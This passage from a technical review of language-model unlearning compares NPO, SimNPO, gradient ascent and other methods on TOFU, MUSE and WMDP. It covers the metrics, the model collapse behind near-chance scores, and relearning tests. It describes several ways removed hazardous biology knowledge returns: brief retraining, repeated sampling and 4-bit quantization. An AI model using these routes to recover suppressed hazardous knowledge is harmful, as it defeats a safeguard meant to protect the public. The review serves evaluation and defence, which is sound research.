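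### Biology against cybersecurity

The benchmark's forget set matches its test questions more closely in biology than in cybersecurity. The biology documents are the questions' source papers, while the cybersecurity documents are only GitHub passages on related topics. Many of the cybersecurity questions also test skills such as reading code and interpreting data formats. A model can learn these skills from ordinary programming text, so they are probably harder to remove without harming its ability to program.

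The scores do not clearly show that either biology or cybersecurity knowledge is easier to remove. In the 2024 experiments, LLMU and RMU removed a larger share of the above-chance accuracy on cybersecurity than on biology, and so did NPO in November 2026. SCRUB, however, removed 31% on cybersecurity and 55% on biology. The cybersecurity results are also harder to interpret because Zephyr-7B starts only 19 points above chance, and the standard error with about 2,000 questions is around one point.

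Li and colleagues argue that biology is a better candidate than cybersecurity for unlearning in practice. Defenders need most of the same cybersecurity knowledge as attackers, while some biological knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, has little use in medicine or defence. For cybersecurity, the researchers suggest offering the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved professionals.

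Their own measurements complicate the argument. RMU reduced Zephyr-7B's virology score to chance but left about two thirds of its above-chance accuracy in computer security, where the score fell from 63 to 50. Virology also lost a greater share than computer security on the larger Yi-34B. The neighbouring subject therefore lost more accuracy in biology than in cybersecurity, even if less of the hazardous material is useful in biology. Ju and colleagues' method had the opposite effect, removing 3% of the above-chance accuracy in subjects close to the biology questions and 10% in subjects close to the cybersecurity ones.

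### What a score of 25% can mean

A WMDP score near 25% can come from a model that has lost the relevant facts or from a broken one that always picks the same letter.

Ju and colleagues' results contain signs of such broken models. After the biology runs, gradient ascent and GradDiff have identical scores to four decimal places on WMDP, on MMLU and on the MMLU subjects closest to biology. After the cybersecurity runs, gradient ascent and RMU match in the same way. Different training methods are very unlikely to match this exactly over thousands of questions unless both models answer every question with the same letter. If they do, differences between scores, such as 0.240 and 0.247 on biology, reflect only how often each letter is correct.

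MMLU can detect a complete collapse of this kind, but it can miss damage to writing. The LLMU model in the 2024 experiments still answered 45.2% of MMLU's multiple-choice questions correctly, well above chance, but scored 1.00 on MT-Bench, the lowest possible score on that test of conversation.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, examined this problem with twelve methods, mainly on WMDP's biology questions. They compared multiple-choice scores with the models' free-form answers. GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and two versions of NPO designed to resist relearning all push the model's predictions away from the original model's. These methods often made the model forget too much and broke its writing on hazardous questions, which RMU and related methods preserved better. General ability also suffered more on tasks that required written answers than on MMLU, so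 a comparison based on MMLU alone makes NPO and SimNPO look better than they are.

The error can also go the other way, because the highest-scoring letter gives no information about an answer that the model would write only occasionally. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, drew many answers from each unlearned model and measured the expected score of the most revealing one among $k$:

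$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\leq j\leq k}S_j\right]$$

Here $S_j$ is the score of the $j$-th answer. For WMDP, a judge model graded written answers from 1 to 3 by how much of the hazardous knowledge they revealed. Leakage rose sharply with $k$ in almost all settings across TOFU, the MUSE news articles and WMDP. Some rise is unavoidable, because the best of many attempts beats a single one even when a model is guessing. However, accuracy based on a single answer letter would not show the rise at all.

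Another way to distinguish lost knowledge from damage is to let the model decline to answer. Gu and colleagues added a refusal option to the multiple-choice questions, and the model unlearned with NPO chose it 94.2% of the time. These refusals could reflect lost knowledge, but the same model often wrote gibberish when it had to write its own answers. Whether gibberish is an acceptable reply to a hazardous question is disputed, but it casts doubt on the refusals, because a damaged model with a fixed preference for one letter would produce the same figure if that letter stood for refusal. Moving the option to a different letter, or adding it to harmless questions that the model should still be able to answer, would show whether the model was responding to the option's meaning.

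## Why the same loss behaves differently from one forget set to another

NPO left models usable after unlearning TOFU's invented authors but did much more damage on MUSE and WMDP. The benchmarks differ in text length, how the model learned the text, overlap between the forget and retain sets, the amount of text to remove, and tuning. Few experiments vary one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so much of what follows is inference.

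### Text length

Zhang and colleagues define NPO's weight using the probability of the whole sequence, so the log-ratio between the current and the original model is a sum over tokens. Suppose unlearning has lowered each token's log-probability by 0.5 on average, which makes a token about 39% less likely. With $\beta=0.1$, a 20-token answer has a log-ratio of −10 and a weight of about 0.54. A passage of 2,048 tokens, the length in MUSE's timing tests, has a log-ratio of −1,024 and a weight of effectively zero. If the code averages over tokens instead, the log-ratio is −0.5 at any length, so the weight is about 0.98 and NPO is almost the same as gradient ascent.

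| Length | Weight with a sum | Weight with an average | Fall in token probability at which the summed weight reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 0.54 | 0.98 | 77% |
| 200 tokens | 0.00009 | 0.98 | 14% |
| 2,048 tokens | $7\times10^{-45}$ | 0.98 | 1.4% |

With a sum, NPO would therefore nearly stop on a MUSE passage well before the model had forgotten it.

Whether NPO sums or averages depends on the code. Fan and colleagues followed the original NPO study on TOFU and adapted their TOFU code for WMDP, but on MUSE they used the benchmark's own implementation. Lee and colleagues give the original NPO formula in the MUSE paper, but the released MUSE code doesn't match it, and SimNPO's code for MUSE carries over the mismatch. Values of $\beta$ may therefore not be comparable between TOFU and MUSE, and the calculation with a sum may not apply to the MUSE runs.

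The MUSE scores fit better with a weight that stayed high. Within one epoch, or about 12 updates, NPO on its own stopped the model from reciting any of the news articles, just as gradient ascent did. A weight that vanished after a 1.4% fall should have left most of the recitation intact, unless the first updates overshot. Some overshoot is possible with AdamW, because its momentum keeps changing the model's parameters for several steps after the gradient has faded.

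The only controlled test of length with a clear result is Fan and colleagues' experiment with Markov chains, where NPO did worse than SimNPO on a mixture of 5-state and 20-state sequences. Those lengths differ fourfold, whereas a MUSE passage is about a hundred times as long as a 20-token answer. NPO's preferred $\beta$ was 0.2 in that run and 1.0 in the companion run, where all the sequences had 20 states, while SimNPO used 4 in both. The runs also differed in what the model had seen before unlearning, so length may not be the only reason NPO's setting changed. A cleaner test would cut the same articles into passages of 20, 200 and 2,048 tokens and unlearn each version with the same code.

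### How the model learned the text

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, kept the facts fixed and varied only the text used to teach them. They used facts about TOFU's fictitious authors and a second set of 862 facts about 100 fictitious people. After fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B on different versions of the text, they unlearned the same facts from each model. They mainly used gradient ascent and a method that subtracts the weight changes of a copy that had memorized the forget set. GradDiff gave the same pattern. They did not test NPO or SimNPO.

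Their score measures how much retained knowledge survives as unlearning gets stronger. Higher is better, and 0.5 means the method removes wanted and unwanted knowledge at the same rate. The score fell when the training text stated the forget facts in three different wordings and the retain facts in one, and it rose when the retain facts had the three wordings.

That comparison mixes variety with repetition, because a fact with three wordings also appears in three training texts. Repetition is a less obvious explanation for another result from Wu and colleagues, that unlearning worked better when every fact had three wordings than when every fact had one. They suggest that varied wording leads the model to store facts in a more structured way, which makes them easier to target, but they did not examine the models' internals to check this.

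The best controlled evidence on NPO is still Fan and colleagues' experiment, in which the model had memorized only half of the forget set through training. NPO failed only on that half.

Knowledge from pre-training is harder to study this way because experimenters rarely control how the model acquired it. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* tests unlearning on claims from papers in the pre-training data of OLMo-3-7B. The researchers wrote two sets of questions about the same claims, ran unlearning on one set and tested the model on both. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers about medical papers before and after NPO with retain training, with all the weights updated.

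| Model | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions on the same claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 78.6 → 67.4 | 66.0 → 68.1 | 58.8 → 59.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.9 → 26.7 | 56.5 → 15.4 | 64.8 → 47.3 |

With the same loss and the same claims, OLMo forgot little beyond the questions it was trained on, while Llama lost the claims in both forms along with much of its general knowledge. One possible reason is that Llama had learned the claims less firmly, since the papers were chosen from OLMo's training data and the questions were checked against OLMo's answers. Models also reportedly forgot more when the paper was less deeply rooted in them, but this finding comes from a qualitative analysis, not a controlled comparison.

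Llama's results also changed with the subject. On computer science papers, its score fell from 93.7 to 70.3 on the questions used for unlearning and rose from 77.6 to 86.4 on the other questions. The difference from the medical papers may come from the training method rather than the claims, because the computer science runs trained LoRA adapters and the medical runs trained all the weights.

### Overlap between forget and retain text

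Wu and colleagues also trained models on paragraphs that each combined many facts about a person, then tried to remove only one or a few facts from each paragraph. The score dropped to about 0.5 in every case except gradient ascent on TOFU's fictional authors with Llama-2-7B. A score of 0.5 means the methods removed the facts to be kept as fast as the facts to be forgotten. When each fact had its own training text, scores were generally around 0.6 or higher.

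Removing everything in a paragraph worked better than removing selected facts. Unlearning also worked better when each fact had its own sentence, even if the paragraph still mixed facts to keep with facts to forget. Wu and colleagues think that facts learned together become strongly correlated in the model. They point to earlier work in which a model trained on varied biographies stored all the facts about a person in its representation of that person's name. An update that weakens one fact by changing that representation would then weaken the others.

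By this standard, TOFU is an easy case because each fact has its own question and answer, and a removal request covers everything about an author. MUSE is easier than it might seem because it removes whole articles and novels, so mixing within a passage cannot explain why NPO failed there. Overlap between passages could still matter, since the news articles share vocabulary and subjects with the retain set. WMDP looks like the hardest of the three, because a paper on a dangerous virus mixes ordinary biology with hazardous detail in the same sentences. This ranking is an extrapolation from fine-tuned models, and Wu and colleagues leave pre-training to future work.

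### The number of forget tokens

Unlearning MUSE's larger news forget sets reduced utility more, but it also involved more updates. TOFU's three tasks have the same problem because Koh and colleagues ran several losses for ten epochs on each, giving the 10% task ten times as many updates as the 1% task.

Forget quality is also hard to compare across the tasks because they have different numbers of questions. The next table therefore converts the p-values from these runs for Llama-2-7B into approximate gaps between the truth-ratio curves of the unlearned and retrained models.

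| Loss | 1% task: p-value, gap | 5% task: p-value, gap | 10% task: p-value, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.007, 0.38 | 0.07, 0.13 | $7\times10^{-7}$, 0.19 |
| NPO | 0.77, 0.15 | 0.79, 0.07 | 0.47, 0.06 |
| Token-level NPO | 0.10, 0.28 | 0.33, 0.10 | 0.003, 0.13 |
| WGA | 0.05, 0.30 | 0.01, 0.16 | $6\times10^{-8}$, 0.21 |

Between the 1% and 10% tasks, the p-value for gradient ascent falls by a factor of about 10,000, even though the gap it tests halves. Much of the apparent deterioration therefore comes from the test. The smaller gap doesn't show that the 10% task is easier, because 40 questions produce wider gaps by chance than 400 do.

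Utility does not have this problem. NPO's drop in utility grew from 1.7% on the 1% task to 2.6% and 6.3% on the two larger tasks, while gradient ascent's was 0.8%, 2.7% and 1.3%. Koh and colleagues chose the best configuration separately for each task, so even these figures do not isolate the effect of forget-set size.

### One name for differently weighted objectives

Fan and colleagues searched different settings for SimNPO on each benchmark. Part of SimNPO's weight is close to 1 for memorized text and fades as the per-token probability falls. The table shows how much of that part remains at a probability of 0.15, the retrained model's average on TOFU. The calculation uses the published formula with no margin and leaves out the length factor.

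| Benchmark | Range of $\beta$ | Weight left at a probability of 0.15 | Retain weight $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 1.5 to 5.5 | 0.11 to 0.00006 | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| MUSE | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.56 to 0.26 | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| WMDP | 0.05 to 7.5 | 0.95 to 0.000001 | 5.0 |

With the TOFU settings, SimNPO has largely stopped acting by the time the model reaches this probability. With the MUSE settings, it still acts at a quarter to a half of its initial strength, assuming the code follows the formula. The WMDP settings range from ones that make SimNPO close to length-weighted gradient ascent to ones that make it stop almost at once, and the retain weight is 20 to 100 times as large as on the other two benchmarks. A claim such as "SimNPO works on TOFU but damages the model on WMDP" therefore reflects a difference in objectives as well as in forget sets.

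A fair comparison should give each method suitable settings, so some retuning is unavoidable, but published scores then combine the effects of the forget set and the hyperparameter search. *EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) varied SimNPO's hyperparameters on the 10% TOFU task and found a range of trade-offs between forgetting and utility.

The model matters too. Batorski and Swoboda compared NPO and SimNPO on WMDP with Llama-3-8B and found the reverse of the order that Fan and colleagues had found with Zephyr-7B. NPO kept an MMLU score of 0.51 and SimNPO 0.44, with similar accuracy on the hazardous biology questions.

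### Experiments that hold the method fixed

In their LUME benchmark, Ramakrishna and colleagues tested unlearning on short stories, synthetic biographies and real biographies, using ten epochs, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and batches of 32 for all three. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model had first memorized all the documents through fine-tuning. Gradient ascent, GradDiff and gradient ascent with a KL term all drove recitation and question-answering scores to zero on every kind of text. NPO's scores fell more slowly, but also toward zero.

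The scores fell at different rates on the three tasks, which Ramakrishna and colleagues take as a sign that some texts are harder to unlearn. Length is unlikely to explain the difference between the stories and the real biographies, since the stories have 150 to 200 words and the biographies 100 to 200. Unlike the stories, the real biographies come from a corpus that OLMo had already seen in pre-training. The benchmark does not separate the effect of this earlier exposure from the effect of the content.

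After ten epochs of NPO, an attacker could still tell which real biographies the model had trained on. On MUSE's news data, with the same learning rate and batch size, NPO destroyed the model in one epoch. If both experiments had summed log-probabilities over tokens with a similar $\beta$, NPO's weight on the gradient should have faded sooner on MUSE's much longer passages. The comparison is loose because the models and code differ, but it is another reason to doubt that summing explains the MUSE results.

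Koh and colleagues offer a closer comparison between question-answer pairs and documents, using one codebase for TOFU and WMDP. On WMDP they trained a 3-billion-parameter StableLM model and chose a version from each method with an MMLU score near 35%, down from 45%. At that level of damage the losses were hard to tell apart:

| Loss | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 53.0 | 35.8 | 45.0 |
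| Gradient ascent | 39.8 | 29.8 | 35.1 |
| NPO | 37.3 | 30.1 | 35.3 |
| Token-level NPO | 40.1 | 29.9 | 35.9 |
| WGA | 38.7 | 29.9 | 36.2 |

NPO leads gradient ascent by 2.5 points on biology, where each score has a standard error of more than one point, and has no lead on cybersecurity. But on TOFU's 10% task, NPO was the only one of these four losses to pass the forget-quality threshold with Llama-2-7B. The fading weight therefore made much less difference on hazardous documents, even with the same code. A loss that fades might still do better at a milder level of unlearning, which a comparison matched at 35% would not show.

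The test format could be part of the reason. Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026) argue in *GROM* that lowering the probability of words in the forget set has little effect on WMDP, because the answer there is a letter, not memorized text. Their own method suppresses tokens on TOFU and MUSE but disrupts internal representations on WMDP. The test format cannot be the full explanation, because NPO did reach the guessing level in Fan and colleagues' experiment. But it may explain why unlearning on WMDP also damages other abilities. To change which letter the model picks, a loss on words has to damage the knowledge or the reading ability behind the choice, and nothing in the loss confines that damage to hazardous knowledge.

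Batorski and Swoboda ran the most direct test of whether one loss suits several forget sets. Their system has a language model write candidate losses as code, tries them out and improves the best ones. They applied the loss it found for TOFU's 5% task elsewhere without changing its form or hyperparameters.

| Measure | Before unlearning | Loss found on TOFU | Loss found for the benchmark itself |
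|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology accuracy | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| MMLU after WMDP unlearning | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| News, verbatim memorization | 58.3 | 42.2 | 18.6 |
| News, PrivLeak (%) | −98.7 | −99.8 | 4.4 |
| News, utility | 54.3 | 50.5 | 48.0 |
| Books, verbatim memorization | 99.6 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| Books, utility | 67.0 | 46.8 | 53.6 |

The TOFU loss transferred well to WMDP, where it removed most of the hazardous knowledge that the test measures and lowered the MMLU score by only three points. It barely worked on the news articles. The model still recited much of the text, and an outsider could identify the forgotten articles as easily as before. The loss removed more of the books, but it greatly reduced the model's utility.

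Summing over tokens cannot have caused this failure, because the system gives every candidate loss the average log-probability per token. Batorski and Swoboda attribute the failure to MUSE's focus on long memorized passages and membership leakage. They did not vary either feature separately, and the base models also differed between benchmarks.

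## Whether bounded losses leave the content recoverable

Most of the scores so far measure a model's single most likely answer immediately after unlearning. A critic of NPO and SimNPO can object that these scores miss the main risk. Both losses stop lowering an answer's probability once it is unlikely, but the weights may still encode it. Further training, repeated attempts at the question or a change in numerical precision might recover it.

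One remedy is to continue unlearning with gradient ascent, but that brings back the collapse that the bounded losses were meant to prevent. In July 2026, Yin and colleagues applied plain gradient ascent to an already unlearned Llama-3.2-1B model, then retrained it on 20 of the forgotten TOFU questions. Its answers to the other forgotten questions scored only 0.040 on ROUGE, so the retraining recovered almost nothing, but the ascent had already reduced the model's utility to zero.

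### The margin cliff

Yin and colleagues call a forgetting loss token-saturating if its push on a correct token vanishes as that token becomes improbable. Formally, for a loss $\ell_f$, a correct token with logit $z_y$ and probability $p$,

$$\left|\frac{\partial \ell_f}{\partial z_y}\right|\leq\rho(p),\qquad \rho(p)\to 0\ \text{ as }\ p\to 0$$

NPO meets this condition in the models they examined, and they treat SimNPO as belonging to the same class. GradDiff does not meet it.

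They compare models by the margin $m$, the log-probability gap introduced earlier between the correct token and its strongest competitor. The margin cliff is their name for the tendency of unlearned models to stop above the retrained model's margin. Part of the argument is simple arithmetic. The strongest competitor cannot have more probability than the correct token leaves over, so

$$m\geq\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

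If the average of the right-hand side is above the retrained model's margin, the unlearned model must be on the higher side of the cliff. This was true in 34 of the 42 combinations of method and model size. The assumed explanation is that training on retained text keeps these log-odds from falling while the push to forget fades.

The fading gradient cannot be the whole explanation. GradDiff's gradient does not fade, yet on the 1B model it stopped at a margin of −2.33, close to NPO's −2.03. UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate a copy of itself with the correct token's logit lowered, isn't token-saturating either, and it stopped at an even higher margin. The evidence therefore counts more against unlearning with a retain term than against bounded losses in particular.

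The table shows results for the 10% TOFU task on the 1B model. The relative probability, $e^m$, is how likely the correct token typically is compared with its strongest competitor. The last two columns give the ROUGE score on the remaining forgotten questions after training on 20 of them, with and without the correction described below.

| Model | Margin | Relative probability | ROUGE after relearning | ROUGE after relearning, with calibration |
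|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | −2.03 | 13% | 0.348 | 0.246 |
| SimNPO | −0.59 | 55% | 0.458 | 0.025 |
| GradDiff | −2.33 | 10% | 0.429 | 0.158 |
| UNDIAL | −0.14 | 87% | 0.381 | 0.282 |
| Retrained model | −4.01 | 2% | – | – |

After SimNPO, the correct token is typically still more than half as likely as the model's first choice, so a small change in the weights can make it the first choice again. Yin and colleagues therefore consider the stopping point fragile. Across 28 models of this size, half of them calibrated, the rank correlation between margin and ROUGE after relearning was 0.91. Much of that correlation reflects the difference between the calibrated and uncalibrated groups. Among the 14 uncalibrated models alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.6.

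The pattern is much weaker on the MUSE news articles. Eleven of thirteen methods stopped within 1.1 of the retrained model's margin, and relearning hardly changed NPO's ROUGE score, which went from 0.046 to 0.045.

### What calibrating the margin changed

Margin calibration is a short extra round of training that adds a forgetting term whose strength depends on the margin instead of the token's probability:

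$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\left(1+e^{\kappa\,(m-m_{\text{retrain}})}\right)$$

With $\kappa=5$, the push is close to full strength when the margin is well above the retrained model's, half strength when the two are equal, and under 1% of full strength when the margin is one unit below. Training still includes the original method's loss, and a KL term on general instructions limits the damage to the model's other behavior.

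Calibration lowered ROUGE after relearning for all 14 methods on the 1B model, from an average of 0.41 to 0.18. It had the same effect in every other setting tested, including larger models and the news articles. Yin and colleagues also tested seven variants of NPO that add protections such as perturbations during training. Without calibration, these variants averaged 0.41 after relearning, worse than plain NPO's 0.35.

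Calibration reduced average TOFU utility from 0.27 to 0.11, and only two of the 14 calibrated models passed the forget-quality threshold. Many also went far past their target. The margin ended 4 units below the retrained model's for NPO, 43 below for SimNPO and 91 below for GradDiff. A likely reason is that SimNPO's and GradDiff's own losses were still changing the models during calibration, while NPO's had almost stopped.

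This overshoot is itself detectable. Before calibration, one membership test separated NPO's forgotten text from unseen text with an AUC of 0.83. After calibration, the AUC was 0.11, which an outsider can turn into 0.89 by reversing the test. Larger models lost less general knowledge. SimNPO's MMLU score fell from 0.479 to 0.347 for the 1B model, but only from 0.667 to 0.650 for the 8B model.

The main version of the method also needs a retrained model to supply the target. A second version takes its target from the original model. On the 1B model, this version gave an average ROUGE of 0.20 after relearning, but lowered utility further, to 0.07.

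### Relearning on TOFU

A forgotten answer that returns after further training may have survived in the weights, or the new training may have taught it again. Testing on questions left out of the new training helps distinguish these cases, but not cleanly on TOFU, because many of its questions name their author. One GradDiff model gave a forgotten author's name as Chen Wei after unlearning and correctly as Hsiao Yun-Hwa after relearning. The question asking for the name was not among the 20 used for relearning, but one of those 20 could still have contained it. If the 20 questions were drawn at random from the 400 in the forget set, they would cover about 13 of the 20 forgotten authors.

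The ROUGE scores have a similar problem, because wrong answers can share much of their wording with the right ones. In the results of Fan and colleagues, a retrained Llama-2-7B scored about 0.39 on the forgotten authors for this reason. NPO's 0.348 after relearning is lower, and training on 100 forgotten questions instead of 20 raised it only to 0.357. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but relearning may have restored little more than the usual form of an answer. SimNPO's 0.458 is better evidence that some facts returned. The relearning tables include the unlearned models and their calibrated versions but not the retrained model. Training that model on the same 20 questions would show how much a model learns from those questions alone.

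Low scores after relearning are ambiguous too. A damaged model may need the new examples just to start writing sentences again. The calibrated GradDiff model answered the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa with repeated punctuation. After relearning, it wrote fluently but still did not supply the name. The amount of relearning also matters. The calibrated version of RMU, a method that disrupts internal representations of the forget text, had a ROUGE of 0.026 after relearning with 50 questions and 0.320 with 100, so a test that ended at 50 would have suggested that the content was gone.

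In a different comparison on the 5% task, Fan and colleagues trained NPO and SimNPO models again for three epochs on 20% of the forget set, using either random questions or those with the shortest answers. SimNPO kept a higher forget quality throughout and lost it more slowly. NPO did worse when the relearning set contained the shortest answers, while SimNPO did about equally well with both sets. This fits the idea that length normalization makes SimNPO unlearn short answers more thoroughly.

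However, SimNPO did worse than NPO in every comparison by Yin and colleagues. On the 10% task, its ROUGE after relearning was 0.458 against NPO's 0.348 at 1B, 0.541 against 0.302 at 3B, and 0.474 against 0.251 at 8B. The models may not have been equally unlearned before relearning. At 1B, the SimNPO model had forgotten less than the NPO model but had higher utility, 0.59 against 0.30. The two comparisons also use different measures, forget quality and ROUGE. A fair ranking would need models matched on either forgetting or utility.

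### Relearning hazardous biology

The evidence for surviving knowledge is stronger on WMDP. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) used NPO to make Zephyr-7B unlearn the biology forget set, then trained it again on samples from that set. Their forgetting score is 1 minus the accuracy on the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, so random guessing scores about 0.75.

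| Model | After three epochs of relearning | After relearning on 60 samples |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| NPO with the added constraint | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Relearning lowered NPO's score from 0.74 to 0.37, which means that the model answered 63% of the questions correctly, about the same as Zephyr-7B before any unlearning. The 60 relearning samples are unlikely to contain the answers to more than a small share of the 1,273 biology questions, so most of the recovered accuracy must come from knowledge that NPO had left in the weights. Relearning may also have repaired the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but that alone would not raise accuracy to 63%.

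The added constraint makes the loss on the forget set nearly flat around the unlearned model, so each relearning step achieves less. It also makes the curvature of the loss uneven, which tends to slow training further. With the constraint, the model reached only 36% accuracy after relearning on 60 samples.

That result is more about speed than removal. When Nguyen and colleagues used the same kind of constraint to keep a safety-trained model from learning harmful behaviour, 1% of responses were harmful after five epochs of harmful training, 50% after 50 epochs and 52.5% after 100. The last figure is close to the 55% and 56% for two competing defences. They conclude that their method slows such training but does not prevent it. A forgetting score of 0.74 could also come from a broken model, as could any WMDP result near chance.

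### Answers that appear only in repeated samples

Sampling many answers involves no training, so it cannot teach the model anything. Suppose a model gives the forgotten fact in 1% of its sampled answers. Its most likely answer would never contain the fact, but the chance that at least one of 128 samples contains it is $1-0.99^{128}\approx 72\%$.

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested this in 2025 with their leak@k metric, which scores the most revealing of $k$ answers. They drew 200 answers per question. On TOFU's 10% task, an answer scored 1 if a separate language model judged that it implied the true answer, and 0 otherwise. On the MUSE news articles, the score was the answer's word overlap with a short reference answer.

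| Model | TOFU, 1 answer | TOFU, 128 answers | News, 1 answer | News, 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| SimNPO | – | – | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Retrained model | 0.169 | 0.622 | – | – |

The retrained model answers 62% of the TOFU questions correctly at least once in 128 attempts, although it was never trained on the forgotten authors. Most of NPO's 74.5% could therefore come from guessing. NPO scores 12 percentage points above the retrained model, compared with 26 points before unlearning, so by this measure it removed about half of what training on those authors had added.

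Some individual answers look like retained knowledge. When the models were asked for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv, the NPO model gave the correct name, Moshe Ben-David, under one of two sampling settings. The retrained model's most revealing answer was still a wrong name, Amos Golan.

The news scores are harder to interpret because the table with NPO's and SimNPO's results doesn't include a retrained model. After 128 answers, both methods score almost the same as the original model. This may overstate their failure to forget, because a model can easily produce short answers by chance. For example, one question asks which number would replace bus route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. The answer, 669, appeared among 64 samples from the NPO model and also among 64 from the retrained model.

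Reisizadeh and colleagues attribute the leaks to the model generating text one token at a time. The most likely answer avoids the first token of the sensitive fact, but if sampling produces that token, the model predicts the rest with high confidence. NPO's weight may contribute, since a large fall in the first revealing token's probability also weakens the training signal that lowers the probability of later tokens.

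On WMDP's biology questions, the NPO model's accuracy stayed at 26% however many answers were sampled, and its written answers were gibberish. But in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with the same loss and base model, 60 samples were enough to restore the original accuracy. A model can therefore reveal nothing under repeated sampling while its weights still hold most of the knowledge.

### Rounding the weights

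Quantization doesn't use the forget set either, and as Abitante and colleagues explain, it can undo unlearning by rounding most weights to the same values as before unlearning. In the earlier rough calculation for MUSE, the largest change to a weight was less than a tenth of the spacing between 4-bit values, so at most about one weight in ten would round differently. At 8 bits, a change of that size is larger than the spacing, so rounding doesn't erase it.

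Earlier experiments they cite found the same pattern. The 8-bit models behaved much like the unrounded ones, while the 4-bit models reverted towards their state before unlearning. Relearning cannot explain why forgotten content returns in this way. The original weights held the content, and unlearning had changed them too little to remove it from the rounded model.

A fading loss is one cause of such small changes. Abitante and colleagues point to another, the low learning rates that developers use to protect retained knowledge, which affect gradient ascent as well as NPO. Their low-rank adapters help developers release a compressed model by making the changes large enough to survive rounding, but changes of that size could still suppress the content without removing it.

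## Whether incoherent output counts as successful unlearning

After gradient ascent or NPO, a model may answer questions about the forgotten content with repeated words or broken sentences. Some researchers accept this because the unwanted content no longer appears. Others consider it a failure, because a model that had never seen the text would still write normally.

### Five answers to one question

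One TOFU question asks for the city and country where the fictional author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The true answer, which *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* uses as an example, is "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait." For ROUGE-L, this answer has ten words, counting "Al-Kuwaiti" as two. The table shows five made-up replies, and its last two columns give the likely scores of a model that replied in the same way to every forget-set question.

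| Kind of answer | Made-up reply | ROUGE-L | Forget quality | PrivLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | "always always always always" | 0.0 | High or low | Near 0 if all text has become improbable, positive if mainly the forget set has |
| Fluent false answer | "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Lisbon, Portugal." | 0.7 | High only if the truth is about as likely as in the retrained model | Positive if the true wording has become unusually improbable |
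| Refusal | "I can't share information about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti." | 0.4 | Low if the knowledge is intact | Negative if the knowledge is intact |
| Truthful "I don't know" | "I don't know where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born." | 0.6 | Probably high | Near 0 |
| Retrained model | "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City." | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

If a lower ROUGE score means better forgetting, gibberish gets a perfect score and the model retrained without the forget data does worst. The retrained model might well guess a person's birthplace from a surname that means "the Kuwaiti".

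Forget quality and PrivLeak depend on the probabilities that the model gives to fixed texts, not on its reply, so the same gibberish can go with different scores. (Using PrivLeak here would require similar questions about authors the model had never seen.)

For the same reason, both scores can distinguish a refusal that hides knowledge from real ignorance. Suppose refusal training only makes the opening word of a normal answer 10,000 times less likely. The per-token probability of every ten-token answer, true or false, then falls by a factor of about 2.5, so the truth ratio in the earlier example of Carmen Montenegro's genre would stay at 0.63, still favouring the true answer. Zhang and colleagues trained models to answer forget-set questions with "I don't know", and forget quality stayed below 0.05 on the 5% and 10% tasks.

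### The case for accepting gibberish

*Large Language Model Unlearning* gives the fullest defence of gibberish. Yao and colleagues consider a developer with little money and only examples of bad output. They argue that one harmful answer among hundreds can destroy a user's trust, so stopping harmful answers should come before producing helpful ones. They expect nonsense or an unrelated reply at best when the developer has no examples of good answers. They want output that differs as much as possible from the unwanted text, and they explicitly reject the retrained model as their goal.

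Zhang and colleagues aim to match the retrained model, but they concede that gibberish, or "I don't know" in answer to everything, may be tolerable to someone who only wants to prevent undesirable output.

Yao and colleagues' results support the argument if one accepts its standard of success. They trained Llama-2-7B with gradient ascent and a KL term on ordinary text. Harmful replies fell from 54% to 2% on the prompts used for unlearning, and from 51.5% to 1% on new ones. In a second experiment, the share of Harry Potter prompts that made the model reproduce the novel fell from 81% to zero, and most of the model's continuations repeated a single text character.

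The argument assumes that nonsense contains none of the unwanted content, which is not always true. After about 200 batches of plain gradient ascent, the loss on harmful text had risen to about 60, but OPT-1.3B was still giving harmful replies. It took about 1,000 batches before the replies were only blank space. The grading instructions in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* count a reply as gibberish if any of it is incoherent, even if it also contains valid information. A high rate of gibberish therefore doesn't prove that the content is absent from the output. Nor does it prove that the content is gone from the weights, as the relearning tests on hazardous biology showed.

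Accepting incoherent output to save resources is also harder to justify than it was in 2023. In a comparison by Gu and colleagues on two A6000 graphics cards, training took 25 minutes with SimNPO, 4 with RMU, and 6 with a method that teaches a model to admit ignorance. Developers who lack examples of good answers no longer have to settle for nonsense.

### Whether the gibberish stays confined

Nonsense about forgotten content is much less acceptable if the model also produces it on other topics. Yao and colleagues found that after about 1,000 batches of plain gradient ascent, their model answered a question about the languages of Europe by repeating the word "Answer". In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, the gradient-ascent model that repeated "always" did so for questions about forgotten authors, retained authors, real authors and world facts.

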